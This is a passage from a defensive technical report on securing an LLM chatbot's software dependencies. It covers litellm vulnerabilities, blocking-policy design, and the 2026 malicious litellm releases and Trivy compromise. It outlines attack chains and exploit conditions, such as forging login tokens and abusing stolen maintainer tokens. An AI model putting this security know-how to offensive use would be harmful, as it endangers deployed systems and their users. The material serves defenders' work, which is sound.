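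GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same accuracy but made different errors. In an average run, GPT-5.5 missed six affected projects and raised about two false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about three and raised about six false alarms, often because it judged unreachable code to be vulnerable. If findings are dismissed on the agent's answer without further review, Claude's errors are safer because it misses fewer affected projects.

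GPT-5.5 often gave "requires configuration" as the reason when the experts had chosen "not reachable". The researchers reviewed five of these cases and found both reasons valid in four, so the scores for reasons are somewhat too harsh. Across four representative models, results were weakest on Python, the main language of LLM applications.

Developers have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher. A more lasting limit is that the agents had only source code, so they could not tell whether a firewall protected the real server or which options its administrator had changed. Those facts determine whether most of the chatbot's litellm findings matter.

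### Ranking the chatbot's litellm flaws

Suppose the chatbot's litellm server is on a private network, uses the default login settings and gives keys only to the shop's own code and a few staff. The ranking would then be:

| Rank | Flaw | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CVE-2026-42208 | A connection to the server |
| 2 | GHSA-4xpc-pv4p-pm3w | A connection, and a false Host header that arrives intact |
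| 3 | CVE-2026-30623 | A connection and a valid key |
| 4 | CVE-2026-35030 | A connection, and a login option that is off by default |

The SQL injection comes first because attackers are already using it and it is easy to exploit. The malicious text goes in the header that normally carries the key, so a customer typing in the chat window cannot send it. An attacker would have to contact the litellm server directly, perhaps from another compromised machine on the shop's network. According to CERT.UG's *LiteLLM Pre-Authentication SQL Injection*, one such request can expose the server's keys and its stored credentials for model providers. CISA's tree calls for a fix within three days, even on a private network, and an investigation. If the investigation finds signs of an attack, the team should replace those credentials, because stolen ones would still work after an upgrade.

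LiteLLM's *Fixed in 1.84.0+* gives three conditions for GHSA-4xpc-pv4p-pm3w to apply: the team runs the litellm server, the version is earlier than 1.84.0, and untrusted clients can reach the server. The chatbot meets the first two. The attacker must also send a false Host header, the part of a web request that names the site. According to the advisory text that GitLab reproduces, most deployments are safe because a layer in front of the server checks this header. But LiteLLM warns that some proxies pass the header on unchanged, so the team should test its own proxy before relying on it. If the server were public and the false header got through, this flaw would also need a fix within three days.

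CVE-2026-30623 ranks lower because the attacker needs a valid key. However, the two flaws ranked above it could give an attacker access to keys or to the pages that create them, and the attacker could then use CVE-2026-30623 to run commands on the server. The upgrade that fixes CVE-2026-30623 also fixes CVE-2026-42271, which must be fixed within 14 days under the tree because it is in the KEV catalogue.

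CVE-2026-35030 comes last, despite a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.4, because the vulnerable code runs only when an optional login method is on, and that method is off by default. When it is on, litellm looks up recent users by the first 20 characters of their login tokens. Tokens signed with the same algorithm begin with the same 20 characters, so an attacker can make one that matches another user's and gain that user's permissions. The team should check the setting on the running server, because a colleague may have changed the default. If the method is on, this flaw moves up to second place, since the attacker needs neither a key nor a false Host header.

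## Setting and enforcing a blocking policy

The ranking shows the chatbot's team what to fix first. Unlike gates, it can't stop anyone from releasing litellm 1.82.6 again next week. A blocking policy sets out which findings each gate blocks, how long the team has to act, and who can grant exceptions.

### Where a gate can stand

A package passes through several places between a developer's laptop and a live server. CNCF's *Software Supply Chain Best Practices v2*, from an industry foundation for cloud software, groups its checks by source code, materials, build pipelines, artefacts and deployment. The chatbot has six places where a gate could stand:

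| Gate | What it stops | What it misses | Cost of a false block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | A bad version before it is installed | Developers who switch the check off | Minutes for one developer |
| Merge request | A change that adds a vulnerable version | Packages missing from the dependency files | One change waits |
| Build | Vulnerable packages in the finished image | Anything the server downloads at startup | The whole team's release waits |
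| Internal package registry | Downloads of a listed version by any project | Installs that bypass the registry, and copied code | Every project that needs the package stops |
| Deployment | An image without a passing scan | Flaws published after deployment | An urgent fix may not reach the server |
| Running system | Further use of a vulnerable component | Attacks before anyone published a record | Customers lose the chatbot |

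Mistakes usually cause more disruption further down the table, except that a registry block can affect every project in the company. A strict rule is therefore least disruptive at the merge request, where the developer still has the change open and can pick another version. But a check at the merge request comes too late to stop a malicious release, which can steal passwords from a laptop as soon as the developer installs it.

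An internal registry is a company's own store of packages, which its installers use in place of PyPI. Microsoft's *Secure Software Supply Chain Framework Practices* recommends saving local copies so that builds don't depend on the public copy staying available. But the registry may also keep a harmful file. If the shop's registry had copied litellm 1.82.8 during the roughly 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined it, the shop's developers could have kept installing it for months. The registry therefore has to check new packages and recheck the ones it already holds.

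The deployment gate needs proof that the exact image being deployed passed its scan. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out that scan results and other release claims are rarely bound cryptographically to the files they describe, so enforcement varies between teams and stages. They propose a gate that checks signed claims before it admits a model, package or container to training, fine-tuning or deployment. In a simple version for the chatbot, the build system would sign a statement containing the image's hash and scan result, and the deployment gate would reject any image whose hash has no signed statement.

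Gates that check software before it goes live do not affect software that is already running. If the team blocks its next release because of the SQL injection, litellm 1.82.6 stays on the server and attackers can still exploit the flaw. The policy therefore needs deadlines for fixing the live system. Shutting down litellm would remove the danger at once, but it would also stop the chatbot, because every customer question passes through litellm.

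### Choosing what triggers a block

A merge gate can reject a vulnerable version of a new dependency, whatever its severity score, whenever a patched version is available, because the developer can easily use that one instead. Singla and colleagues found that most of the vulnerable versions that coding agents chose had a patched alternative.

Old findings need a different rule, because blocking on every match in a first scan would halt every release. OWASP's component standard, in the copy hosted by Ecosyste.ms, warns that mandates that stop development are themselves security risks, and recommends phasing controls in. But a policy that blocks only new findings would let the old ones stay forever. Giving each old finding a deadline avoids both problems.

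"New" has to mean new to the application. If someone publishes an advisory overnight for a package the chatbot has used for a year, the merge gate shouldn't block a developer who corrects a spelling mistake the next morning. The developer didn't introduce the flaw and would only come to see the gate as a nuisance. The gate should compare the findings before and after the change, and leave the overnight finding to the deadline rule.

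When no fix exists, blocking the build doesn't help the developer, who has no patched version to install. It is more useful to require the team to remove the component or contain the flaw, for example by switching off the affected feature. A rule that treats a missing severity score as zero would let through flaws that nobody has assessed, which are now common because NIST has stopped scoring many CVEs.

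A team also has to decide what the gate does when the scanner fails. Letting changes through unscanned can admit vulnerabilities, but blocking them can hold up a security fix. Failed scans, like Trivy's in the Docker Hub study, are common on a busy build system. A reasonable compromise is to allow merges with a warning but block deployments, since a later gate can still catch a bad merge.

Somebody must be able to grant exceptions. According to the same OWASP standard, reproduced on Xygeni's *OWASP Software Component Verification Standard* page, risk managers and business decision makers must decide which risks are acceptable, because tools cannot. A security engineer can explain how an attack works, but whoever answers for the chatbot's customers should share the decision to accept the risk. Exceptions also need an end date. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes Ken Dunham of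 the security firm Qualys saying that accepted risk becomes unacceptable over time. Someone may publish an exploit for the flaw, or a colleague may open a network port that had to stay closed for the exception to be safe.

### An example policy for the chatbot

These rules set deadlines using CISA's decision tree, with some changes for the chatbot. A "match" is a vulnerability record that covers a component version used in the application.

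1. Every gate rejects a package version that a vulnerability database lists as malicious. Nobody can grant an exception. If the version has already run, the team isolates the machine and replaces every credential on it.
2. Merges, builds and deployments stop for any match in the KEV catalogue, or with a reliable public report of attacks. The team fixes or contains the flaw on the live server within three days and looks for signs of a break-in.
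3. A merge request may not add a match if a version without it is available.
4. Every other match gets a deadline from CISA's tree, counted from the first scan that reports it. When the deadline passes, deployments stop. Two kinds of component count as public even on the private network: litellm, because it holds the keys to other services, and anything that opens files from outside the shop.
5. A change that removes matches and adds none may pass rules 2 to 4, even if other matches remain.
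6. If no fix exists, the same deadline applies to removing the component or containing the flaw.
7. If CISA has not said whether attackers can automate an attack or how much control it gives, the team assumes the worse answer until a named engineer has checked.
8. A scan counts as failed if the tool crashes, its database is more than a day old, or its component list has shrunk by more than a tenth without explanation. Merges then continue with a warning and deployments stop. The engineer on call may release an urgent fix, but must scan it within 24 hours.
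9. An exception requires approval from a security engineer and the chatbot's product owner, neither of whom wrote the change. No AI agent may approve one. It names one flaw and one exact file or image, gives the reason and any containment, and lasts at most 30 days. For a confirmed false match, it can last until the image changes. Any exception ends early if its stated conditions change or attackers start using the flaw.
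10. During an outage, the team may return to the previous image unless rule 1 forbids it. The deadlines keep running.

Without Rule 5, one remaining flaw would block an upgrade that fixes two others, even though the upgrade would make the application safer.

The numbers are judgement calls. A hospital might allow exceptions for a week at most, while a two-person team might have to let one person approve them alone.

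### Eight findings under two policies

A simpler policy would block everything with a CVSS rating of high or critical (a score of 7.0 or more). The table compares the two policies on eight findings, assuming that both start today. All but the last are real flaws or releases, but the situations around them are invented, such as the chatbot's vLLM image containing PyTorch 2.5.1.

| Finding | Rating | Example policy | "High or critical" rule |
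|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208, SQL injection in litellm 1.82.6 | Critical | Blocks at once | Blocks |
| GHSA-4xpc-pv4p-pm3w, management pages in litellm 1.82.6 | High | Blocks after 3 days | Blocks |
| CVE-2026-35030, login tokens in litellm 1.82.6 | Critical | Blocks after 3 days | Blocks |
| CVE-2026-30623, running commands in litellm 1.82.6 | Critical | Finds no match | Finds no match |
| Malicious litellm 1.82.8 in the internal registry | Usually none | Blocks at once | Blocks because of other flaws |
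| GHSA-4xpc-pv4p-pm3w, reported in the patched 1.83.10 build | High | Allows the upgrade, then blocks after 3 days | Blocks the upgrade |
| CVE-2025-32434, model loading in PyTorch 2.5.1 | Critical | Blocks after 14 days, unless there is an exception | Blocks |
| Unfixed flaw in a system tool the chatbot never runs | High | Allows until the next system upgrade | Blocks |

On the first day, the example policy blocks two of the eight findings and the severity rule blocks seven. If nobody acts for two weeks, the example policy will block six. The policies therefore differ mainly in how much time they give the team and what it can release in the meantime.

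The false block occurs if the team chooses the patched 1.83.10 release of litellm to avoid the other changes in 1.84.0. The patched release fixes both the SQL injection and the management-page flaw, but the scanner identifies it as the unpatched 1.83.10 and still reports the management-page flaw. The severity rule would then block the upgrade, leaving the server on 1.82.6 with a flaw that attackers are already using. The example policy allows the upgrade under rule 5, but wrongly blocks a later deployment once the three-day deadline passes. The team clears that block by checking the build against LiteLLM's notice and granting an exception for that image's hash.

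PyTorch is the justified exception. The flaw matters here because the shop downloaded its model file from a stranger. The team judges that an attacker cannot automate the attack, because somebody at the shop has to choose and load the file. PyTorch counts as public under rule 4, so the tree sets a 14-day deadline. The upgrade will take longer because of the GPU. In the meantime, the team converts the model to safetensors in an isolated environment, sets vLLM to load only that format, and blocks downloads of other models, so the vulnerable loader no longer runs. With those controls in place, a 30-day exception is reasonable, but it ends immediately if somebody turns pickle loading back on.

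The severity rule leads to the wrong response to litellm 1.82.8. Malware records usually have no severity score, so the rule catches only the SQL injection that a full range test reports for this version. The developer would upgrade without learning that attackers may already have stolen every password on the machine.

Neither policy catches CVE-2026-30623, whose CVE entry names no package, though the upgrade for the SQL injection fixes it too.

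The severity rule is faster. GitHub published the SQL injection advisory on 24 April with enough information for a severity gate to act that day. Under the example policy, the chatbot team would have had until 27 April to respond, unless it saw a report of attacks sooner. The Hacker News reported that exploitation began within 36 hours of disclosure, so three days would have been too long. The severity rule wouldn't have removed the deployed version either, but it might have prompted someone to check it. A team with few dependencies and quick upgrades could reasonably block on severity as well, provided it keeps rule 5 and a way to grant exceptions.

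### Clearing a blocked finding

Upgrading is usually the best way to clear a finding, and for litellm it is fairly easy. The team changes the pin to a release that includes the later fixes, such as 1.84.3, regenerates the lockfile and checks that Starlette is at 1.0.1 or later. It then runs its tests, rebuilds and scans the image, and deploys it. Finally, it reads the version from the running server, because a deployment can fail quietly and leave the old container in place.

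Upgrading PyTorch is harder because the layers of GPU software have to be compatible with each other. vLLM contains code compiled for a particular PyTorch release, so installing a newer PyTorch can stop vLLM from starting. The team has to find a vLLM release built for the patched PyTorch. That PyTorch is built for a particular version of CUDA, which needs a recent enough Nvidia driver. The driver is installed on the host machine, where other teams' programs may depend on the current version. Newer builds also sometimes drop support for older GPUs.

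Even if everything starts, the new vLLM version may use different GPU routines, and small numerical differences can change the model's answers. The shop would need to repeat its tests of answer quality, speed and memory use, so a one-line security fix can take weeks.

A backported patch avoids most of this work if the maintainer or a distributor publishes one, since it changes only the faulty code. An organization can patch open-source software itself, but it would have to reapply the patch to every later release. ReversingLabs describes maintaining a patched copy as costly and sometimes unreasonable. Microsoft's *Maturity model implementation guide* includes rebuilding open-source packages on an organization's own trusted system only at the last of its four levels.

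Removing a component also removes all its flaws, including undiscovered ones. The team can easily remove the unused system tool by deleting it from the image's build instructions or choosing a smaller base image. Removing litellm would take more work. The shop's code could call vLLM and the hosted model directly, but the team would have to rebuild the fallback and key management.

Containment makes a flaw harder to reach but doesn't remove it. Turning off litellm's error logging closes the known route to the SQL injection, and a firewall rule can allow connections only from the shop's own code. The team should test the containment by trying the blocked route. It should also plan the permanent fix the same day, since a contained flaw is easy to forget when it causes no visible trouble.

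### Evidence that gates and update requests work

Sharma and colleagues came close to testing a gate directly. Their check rejected out-of-date versions and named the current one, and the coding agents then nearly always moved to the newest release. Wang, Wu and colleagues also found that supplying suitable versions worked far better than a general warning. Both results suggest that a gate should name a version that will pass. However, both studies tested AI models, and people under deadline pressure may look for a way around the gate.

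Some tools make automatic update requests: they open a merge request with the fixed version already filled in, and the developer reviews it. Microsoft's guide puts automated patching at its second level, just above an inventory and scanning, to shorten the time to repair. The evidence from LLM repositories is only indirect. Liu and colleagues recorded quick updates in a few repositories, but more attentive maintainers, rather than automatic requests, may explain them.

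The opposite danger is alert fatigue, in which people receive so many unhelpful warnings that they stop reading them. In the repositories that Zhou and colleagues checked by hand, a gate that blocked on every report would have been correct in about one of every 13 blocks. ARMO, which sells security monitoring, reports that it removed roughly 90% of findings on AI workloads by keeping only those in code that the program had loaded and run. That would make a list much easier to work through, but the figure doesn't show how many alerts were removed correctly, and code that hasn't run yet may run later.

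These numbers show why developers might tire of alerts, but they don't measure whether developers do. A team can check its own records for signs of this fatigue, such as exceptions approved within seconds or the same reason pasted into every request.

### Measuring the policy

The time to fix should run from the day a scanner could first have matched the flaw to the day the fixed version is live. Counting only closed findings understates this time. If the team fixes ten findings in two days each and leaves ten others open for 90 days, the median for closed findings is two days, even though half the findings are still open. It is better to report the share of findings fixed within the deadline and list everything overdue.

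The share of builds blocked is harder to interpret, because a low figure could mean that developers choose safe versions or that the gate is broken, while a high one could mean many real flaws or many false alarms. The team should record whether each block led to a changed dependency, led to an exception or turned out to be a false match. If most were false matches, the trigger needs changing.

The average age of exceptions can stay low even when some are very old, because new ones keep being added. The age of the oldest exception and the number of renewals are more useful measures. The product owner should treat an exception on its fourth renewal as a permanent decision.

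A team can find faulty gates before an attack by trying to get a vulnerable package past them. Each month, a team member could add litellm 1.82.6 to a throwaway service that has no real credentials or network access, then try to deploy it. Each gate needs its own attempt, because a package stopped at the merge request never reaches the deployment check. The tester should also try pushing a change without a merge request, installing directly from PyPI and switching the scanner off, because people often bypass gates by mistake in these ways.

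### What official guidance and law require

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains jointly with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends that organisations keep an SBOM and an AI-BOM, make sure that known vulnerabilities are mitigated at deployment and throughout the system's life, and keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved. The guidance is advisory and sets no severity threshold or deadline, leaving each organisation to set priorities from its own risk assessment. It also warns that the effectiveness of AI security tools can be hard to verify.

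OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists 191 testable requirements at three levels and has a chapter on supply-chain security for models. Level 1 covers every AI system. Level 2 is for production and customer-facing systems, which would include the chatbot. OWASP says most production systems should aim for at least Level 2. Companies have to meet the standard only if they adopt it or a contract requires it.

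*付録 C* ("Appendix C") is a Japanese translation of the standard's appendix on code written with AI help, and its wording may differ from version 1.0. At Level 2, it requires automatic scanners to run on every merge request that contains AI-generated code, and critical findings to block the merge. The scanners it lists look for bugs in the code itself, so they would not replace dependency matching. At Level 1, it bars autonomous agents from approving, merging, signing or deploying what they have generated. The example policy bars agents from approving exceptions for the same reason.

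The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding law for hardware and software products sold or supplied commercially in the EU. From 11 December 2027, it requires manufacturers to supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where applicable and on the basis of a risk assessment. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operational conditions, so neither a CVE match nor a high CVSS score is enough to establish that a product has one. A manufacturer that releases a product with an unreachable flaw should keep the evidence that the flaw is unreachable.

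Several other duties bear directly on dependencies:

- Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free open-source ones.
- They must draw up an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies. For the chatbot, that minimum would include litellm but could leave out Starlette.
- If they find a flaw in a component, they must report it to the maintainer and remedy it in their own product. If they write a fix, they must share it.
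- They must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.
- They must remedy vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, provide security updates separately from new features.

The last duty could be difficult for products built on GPU software, where a security fix may require a new version of the whole framework.

Reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. Manufacturers report once, through a single platform, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The reporting duties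 also cover products supplied before December 2027, but the Act's other requirements apply to those products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date.

A chatbot that runs only on the shop's own website is probably outside the Act, because the shop doesn't supply it as a product. That could change if the shop offered a mobile app in the EU, even a free one. The Act counts remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. If the app's support chat depended on the litellm server, that server could fall under the Act too.

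Gates that comply with a security framework can still miss important attacks. *Closing the Chain* (2025) compared the tasks in security frameworks with the techniques used in the attacks on SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils. It warns that tasks missing from the frameworks leave products vulnerable and give their makers a false sense of security.

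## Malicious releases and flaws no database lists yet

The gates in the example policy rely on records, so they cannot stop a harmful release that nobody has reported or a flaw that its finders are keeping private. Litellm had both problems in 2026. Attackers published malicious versions in March and October. In October, the maintainers also began giving some customers a fix for a severe flaw before telling the public about it.

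### March: stolen credentials and a compromised scanner

The March attack began with Trivy, one of the free scanners in the studies above. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used a Trivy service account to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attackers also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, which runs the scanner in GitHub's automated builds. A project that specified an old, trusted tag could therefore receive the attackers' code.

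LiteLLM used Trivy to scan its own builds. Dholakia and Jaff name three weaknesses that exposed its publishing credentials:

- Every build step ran in the same environment.
- The credentials for PyPI and the container registries were stored there as fixed values, which any step could read.
- The build fetched Trivy without pinning a version.

The maintainers believe that a compromised copy of Trivy read the credentials during a scan and that the attackers then used them to publish.

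At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded litellm 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The harmful code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even if no program imported litellm, so reachability analysis would not have helped. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how one user found the malware because a bug in it used up all his computer's memory. Without that bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

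LiteLLM reported that the two versions were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The download count supports PyPI's figure. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times, which over 40 minutes would be about 3,000 downloads a minute, while PyPI puts litellm's normal rate across all versions at about 1,700 a minute. A team checking its logs should use the wider window in Dholakia and Jaffer's notice, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

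The releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, according to *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026). SOCRadar, a security company, cites an August analysis that found the exposure had begun before the PyPI upload. A team should therefore check whether it ran the poisoned Trivy, even if it never installed either litellm version.

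### October: a malicious release from the official pipeline

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system, adopted short-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and began signing its container images. In October an attacker took over the accounts that controlled this system.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental server on which AI agents could propose code changes. Staff soon removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. The server held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and this token gave far more access than the agents needed.

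On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the server and copy the owner's token, then used the owner's access to steal tokens from two engineers. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch litellm from a malicious repository but could not get the change approved. They then used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and made the change.

A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, so relaxing it may only have made the attack harder to notice.

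On 21 October the official pipeline built, signed and published litellm 1.107.0, which contained a credential stealer and a backdoor that checked for new code every hour. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of the incident, lists `latest` and `main-stable` among the affected container tags. Anyone who pulled one of those tags during the attack could have received the malware, whereas the official image had been safe in March because it pinned its dependencies.

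### When a scanner could have matched the releases

The times below are in UTC. The March quarantine time is LiteLLM's reported upload time plus PyPI's figure for how long the release was up before quarantine. Snyk gives a slightly later quarantine time, about 13:38.

| Event | litellm 1.82.7, March | litellm 1.107.0, October |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to PyPI | 24 March, 10:39 | 21 October, 11:39 |
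| PyPI stopped downloads | 24 March, about 13:11 | 21 October, 13:23 |
| Python advisory published | 24 March, 16:15 | Not known |
| OSV's malware record listed the version | 24 March, 22:11 | By 29 October, 14:30 |
| GitHub advisory published | 25 March, 14:25 | Not known |

The March advisory times come from OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) and OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026). A scanner that used the Python advisories could not have matched version 1.82.7 until more than five hours after its upload, and PyPI had already stopped the downloads by then.

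The malware record gives only an upper limit for 1.107.0, because OSV does not show when it first added that version. A human reader could have learned of the attack the day it happened from Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), a security company's warning published at 13:41, 18 minutes after PyPI froze the release.

### What a signature can prove

A signature shows which key or build system signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since. Provenance is a signed statement of where and how the file was built, but neither it nor a signature shows that the code is harmless.

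A provenance check could have helped in March, because the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal build. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, a system that gives the build service a short-lived credential for each upload instead of a stored, permanent one. The system also lets users check whether a release came from the project's usual workflow. If LiteLLM had been using it, the two uploads would have looked unusual to anyone who checked.

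The October release did come from the usual workflow, so its signature was valid. But OSV found three files in the package that were not in the source code tagged 1.107.0. Comparing the package with that source before installing it would have revealed them. LiteLLM had made the same comparison for older releases after the March attack.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key two days after the October attack, and in November it switched to signing without a stored key. This leaves no stored key to steal, but an attacker who controls the release pipeline could probably still get a valid signature.

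### Pins, hashes and malware checks

The chatbot pins litellm to exactly version 1.82.6, which would have kept out all three malicious versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of litellm installations at the time had no pin and fetched the newest version. SOCRadar lists DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI among the packages that could install litellm without pinning its version.

A version number alone doesn't identify a file, because a release on PyPI can include several files and its maintainer can add more. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, which makes it harder to poison an old version. A lockfile with hashes also protects against files added to newer releases. Many developers record their packages with `pip freeze`, which saves versions but not hashes.

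The same applies to containers and build tools. A tag such as `latest` can later point to a different image, but a digest always identifies the same image because it is a hash of that image. The equivalent for a GitHub Action is a full commit hash. A project that had pinned trivy-action to a commit from before 19 March would have kept using that commit when the tags changed.

But pins only delay the decision to trust new code. If the shop had upgraded to 1.107.0 while that release was available, its lockfile would have recorded the malicious file's hash.

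Registries can look for harmful code before anyone writes an advisory. PyPI works with outside researchers who scan new packages, and it can quarantine a package automatically when enough trusted reporters flag it. It quarantined telnyx this way, another package hit in March after the Trivy compromise. Even so, the malicious telnyx releases were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

Automated checks gave mixed results on litellm. The OpenSSF Package Analysis project's report on version 1.82.8 is dated 11:15 on 24 March, about 40 minutes before a user first reported the malware to PyPI, but it didn't appear in OSV's record until 26 March. In the same record, Amazon Inspector, Amazon's scanning service, reported finding no code in version 1.107.0 that stole credentials or opened a backdoor. A company can run such checks on every new package in its internal registry, but a clean result doesn't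 prove that a package is safe.

### Waiting before accepting a new version

A waiting period, also called a dependency cooldown, makes an installer ignore versions published in the last few days. The hope is that someone will discover a malicious release before the wait ends. In uv, a Python package installer, a three-day wait takes two lines of configuration:

```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
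```

The table shows how three waiting periods would have worked. The middle columns assume that a developer without the setting had already downloaded the malicious file, leaving a copy in the company's internal registry. The last column assumes that the SQL injection fix reached PyPI at the same time as its advisory. It compares the end of the wait with the start of attacks, which came within 36 hours.

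| Wait | Malicious versions direct from PyPI | Stored copy of 1.82.7, scanner using GitHub advisories | Stored copy of 1.107.0, scanner using OSV's malware record | SQL injection fix allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Stopped | Exposed for nearly 4 hours | Could be exposed for up to 7 days | 12 hours before the 36-hour mark |
| 3 days | Stopped | Stopped | Could be exposed for up to 5 days | 1.5 days after it |
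| 7 days | Stopped | Stopped | Could be exposed for up to 27 hours | 5.5 days after it |

For direct downloads, a one-day wait would have been enough in both attacks and for telnyx. Longer waits help only when discovery or record-keeping is slow. The figures for 1.107.0 are worst cases, because OSV may have listed it well before 29 October. A team can avoid the problem by deleting versions from its own registry as soon as PyPI quarantines them.

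A uv setting also doesn't affect container images. A team that pulled litellm's `latest` image on 21 October could have received the malware on the day it came out.

PyPI recommends waiting before installing a new release and gives three days as an example. Willison calls waiting periods "our best defense right now", though with some hesitation, because they depend on someone else spotting the attack. If everyone waited, fewer people would run a new release early enough to notice a problem. This concern partly applies to the March attack, which was discovered when the malware crashed a user's computer. But researchers and automated tools can inspect a package without using it in production, and the OpenSSF report on 1.82.8 shows that they can do so quickly.

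These cases give little reason to choose seven days over three. Both attacks were easy to notice and hit a very popular package. Malware that waited a week before doing anything, or that hit a package with few users, could go undetected for longer than any of these periods.

### Exempting security fixes

A waiting period shouldn't hold back a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose dependency updates, skip the wait for security fixes by default. For the chatbot, an exemption could work like this:

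1. The scanner matches the installed version to an advisory in a reviewed database.
2. The update tool finds the lowest version that fixes the flaw. If this version is already old enough, the team installs it normally.
3. Otherwise, the team waives the wait for that version alone and records its hash.
4. The new version still goes through the malware check, and its first run takes place on a machine with no real credentials.

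The first step matters because an attacker can lie about what a release contains. The October attacker had owner access to LiteLLM's GitHub repositories and might have been able to publish an advisory there telling users to upgrade to 1.107.0. A tool that trusted any notice from the project could then have installed that version without waiting. GitHub reviews advisories before adding them to its main database, which makes this harder.

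An exemption cannot help when a fix comes out before its advisory, as LiteLLM's SQL injection fix did, because the update tool can't yet identify the release as a security fix. Part of the wait would already have passed by the time the advisory appeared, so the real delay would have been shorter than the table indicates. But anyone who studied the release could have found the flaw while cautious teams were still waiting to install it.

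### Limiting what a scanner can reach

A security scanner is a good target for attackers because it runs often, it reads a lot of sensitive material, and developers tend to trust it. A compromised scanner could steal the credentials it can access or report a vulnerable image as clean.

A dependency scanner needs to read the files it checks and get an up-to-date copy of the vulnerability database, but it doesn't need permission to publish anything. The shop should run Trivy in a separate job that has a copy of the container image but no passwords or deployment keys. The job should use a pinned version of Trivy and output only the scan report. A different job that never runs Trivy should hold the deployment credentials. LiteLLM planned a similar separation of tests, scans and publishing after March.

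Blocking most network access helps too. If the team downloads the vulnerability database in an earlier step, the scan can run offline, and a compromised scanner would have no easy way to send out what it read.

LiteLLM's experimental server shows that AI agents need the same limits. A token that could only propose changes to one repository would have given the October attacker much less access. Cancelling the exposed key in May would have blocked the route the attacker took.

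Scanners can have vulnerability records too, so a team should include its scanners and build tools in its inventory. The Trivy compromise, CVE-2026-33634, entered the KEV catalogue on 26 March, a week after the poisoned release. The listing came too late for LiteLLM, which had been attacked two days earlier.

### Free of malware but still vulnerable

Avoiding new releases also has risks. In March LiteLLM checked 20 of its recent PyPI releases, from 1.81.3 to 1.82.6, and listed them all as clean. All 20 turned out to be in the range of versions affected by the management-page flaw, and eight, including the chatbot's 1.82.6, were also in the range for the SQL injection flaw.

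LiteLLM's new release of 30 March, 1.83.0, still had the SQL injection flaw. A team that moved to it would have had to upgrade again, to 1.83.7, once the advisory came out. Each pinned version therefore needs a review date. For the chatbot, updating all packages weekly, but only to versions at least three days old, would keep the pins current without installing releases the day they come out.

### Flaws that people know about but have not published

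Some flaws have no public record because nobody has found them. Others have been reported privately, but the software's maintainers have not yet fixed them.

AI tools can help researchers find more flaws to report, but attackers with similar tools may find the same flaws before a scanner has any record to match.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), for example, describes how researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search litellm's code. They found a way to bypass the login for MCP connections (CVE-2026-59822) and a way for logged-in users to run commands with full control of the server (CVE-2026-59821). They also scanned about 3,000 litellm servers on the public internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or needed no login. No version check would find that problem, because it comes from how the team set up the server.

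The security firm Trail of Bits has finished auditing litellm's code in a programme run with OpenAI. The audit found more flaws, and LiteLLM plans to release the fixes over three to four weeks. Until each advisory is published, a scan can report no flaws in an up-to-date litellm even though the maintainers know of some.

A flaw's database record can also appear weeks after the fix. LiteLLM released versions 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5 on 27 October. OffSeq's Threat Radar (2026), a site that tracks vulnerabilities, lists a critical flaw in earlier versions that lets outsiders read files without logging in. The flaw's CVE entry, CVE-2026-145672, appeared on 6 December, 40 days after those releases.

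### Private fixes before public advisories

LiteLLM now sends its most severe fixes to a private package registry first. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) explains that publishing a fix is now almost the same as publishing the flaw, because anyone can give the changed code to an AI model and ask what the change repairs. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer now assume that attackers will act once a fix is released, without waiting for the advisory.

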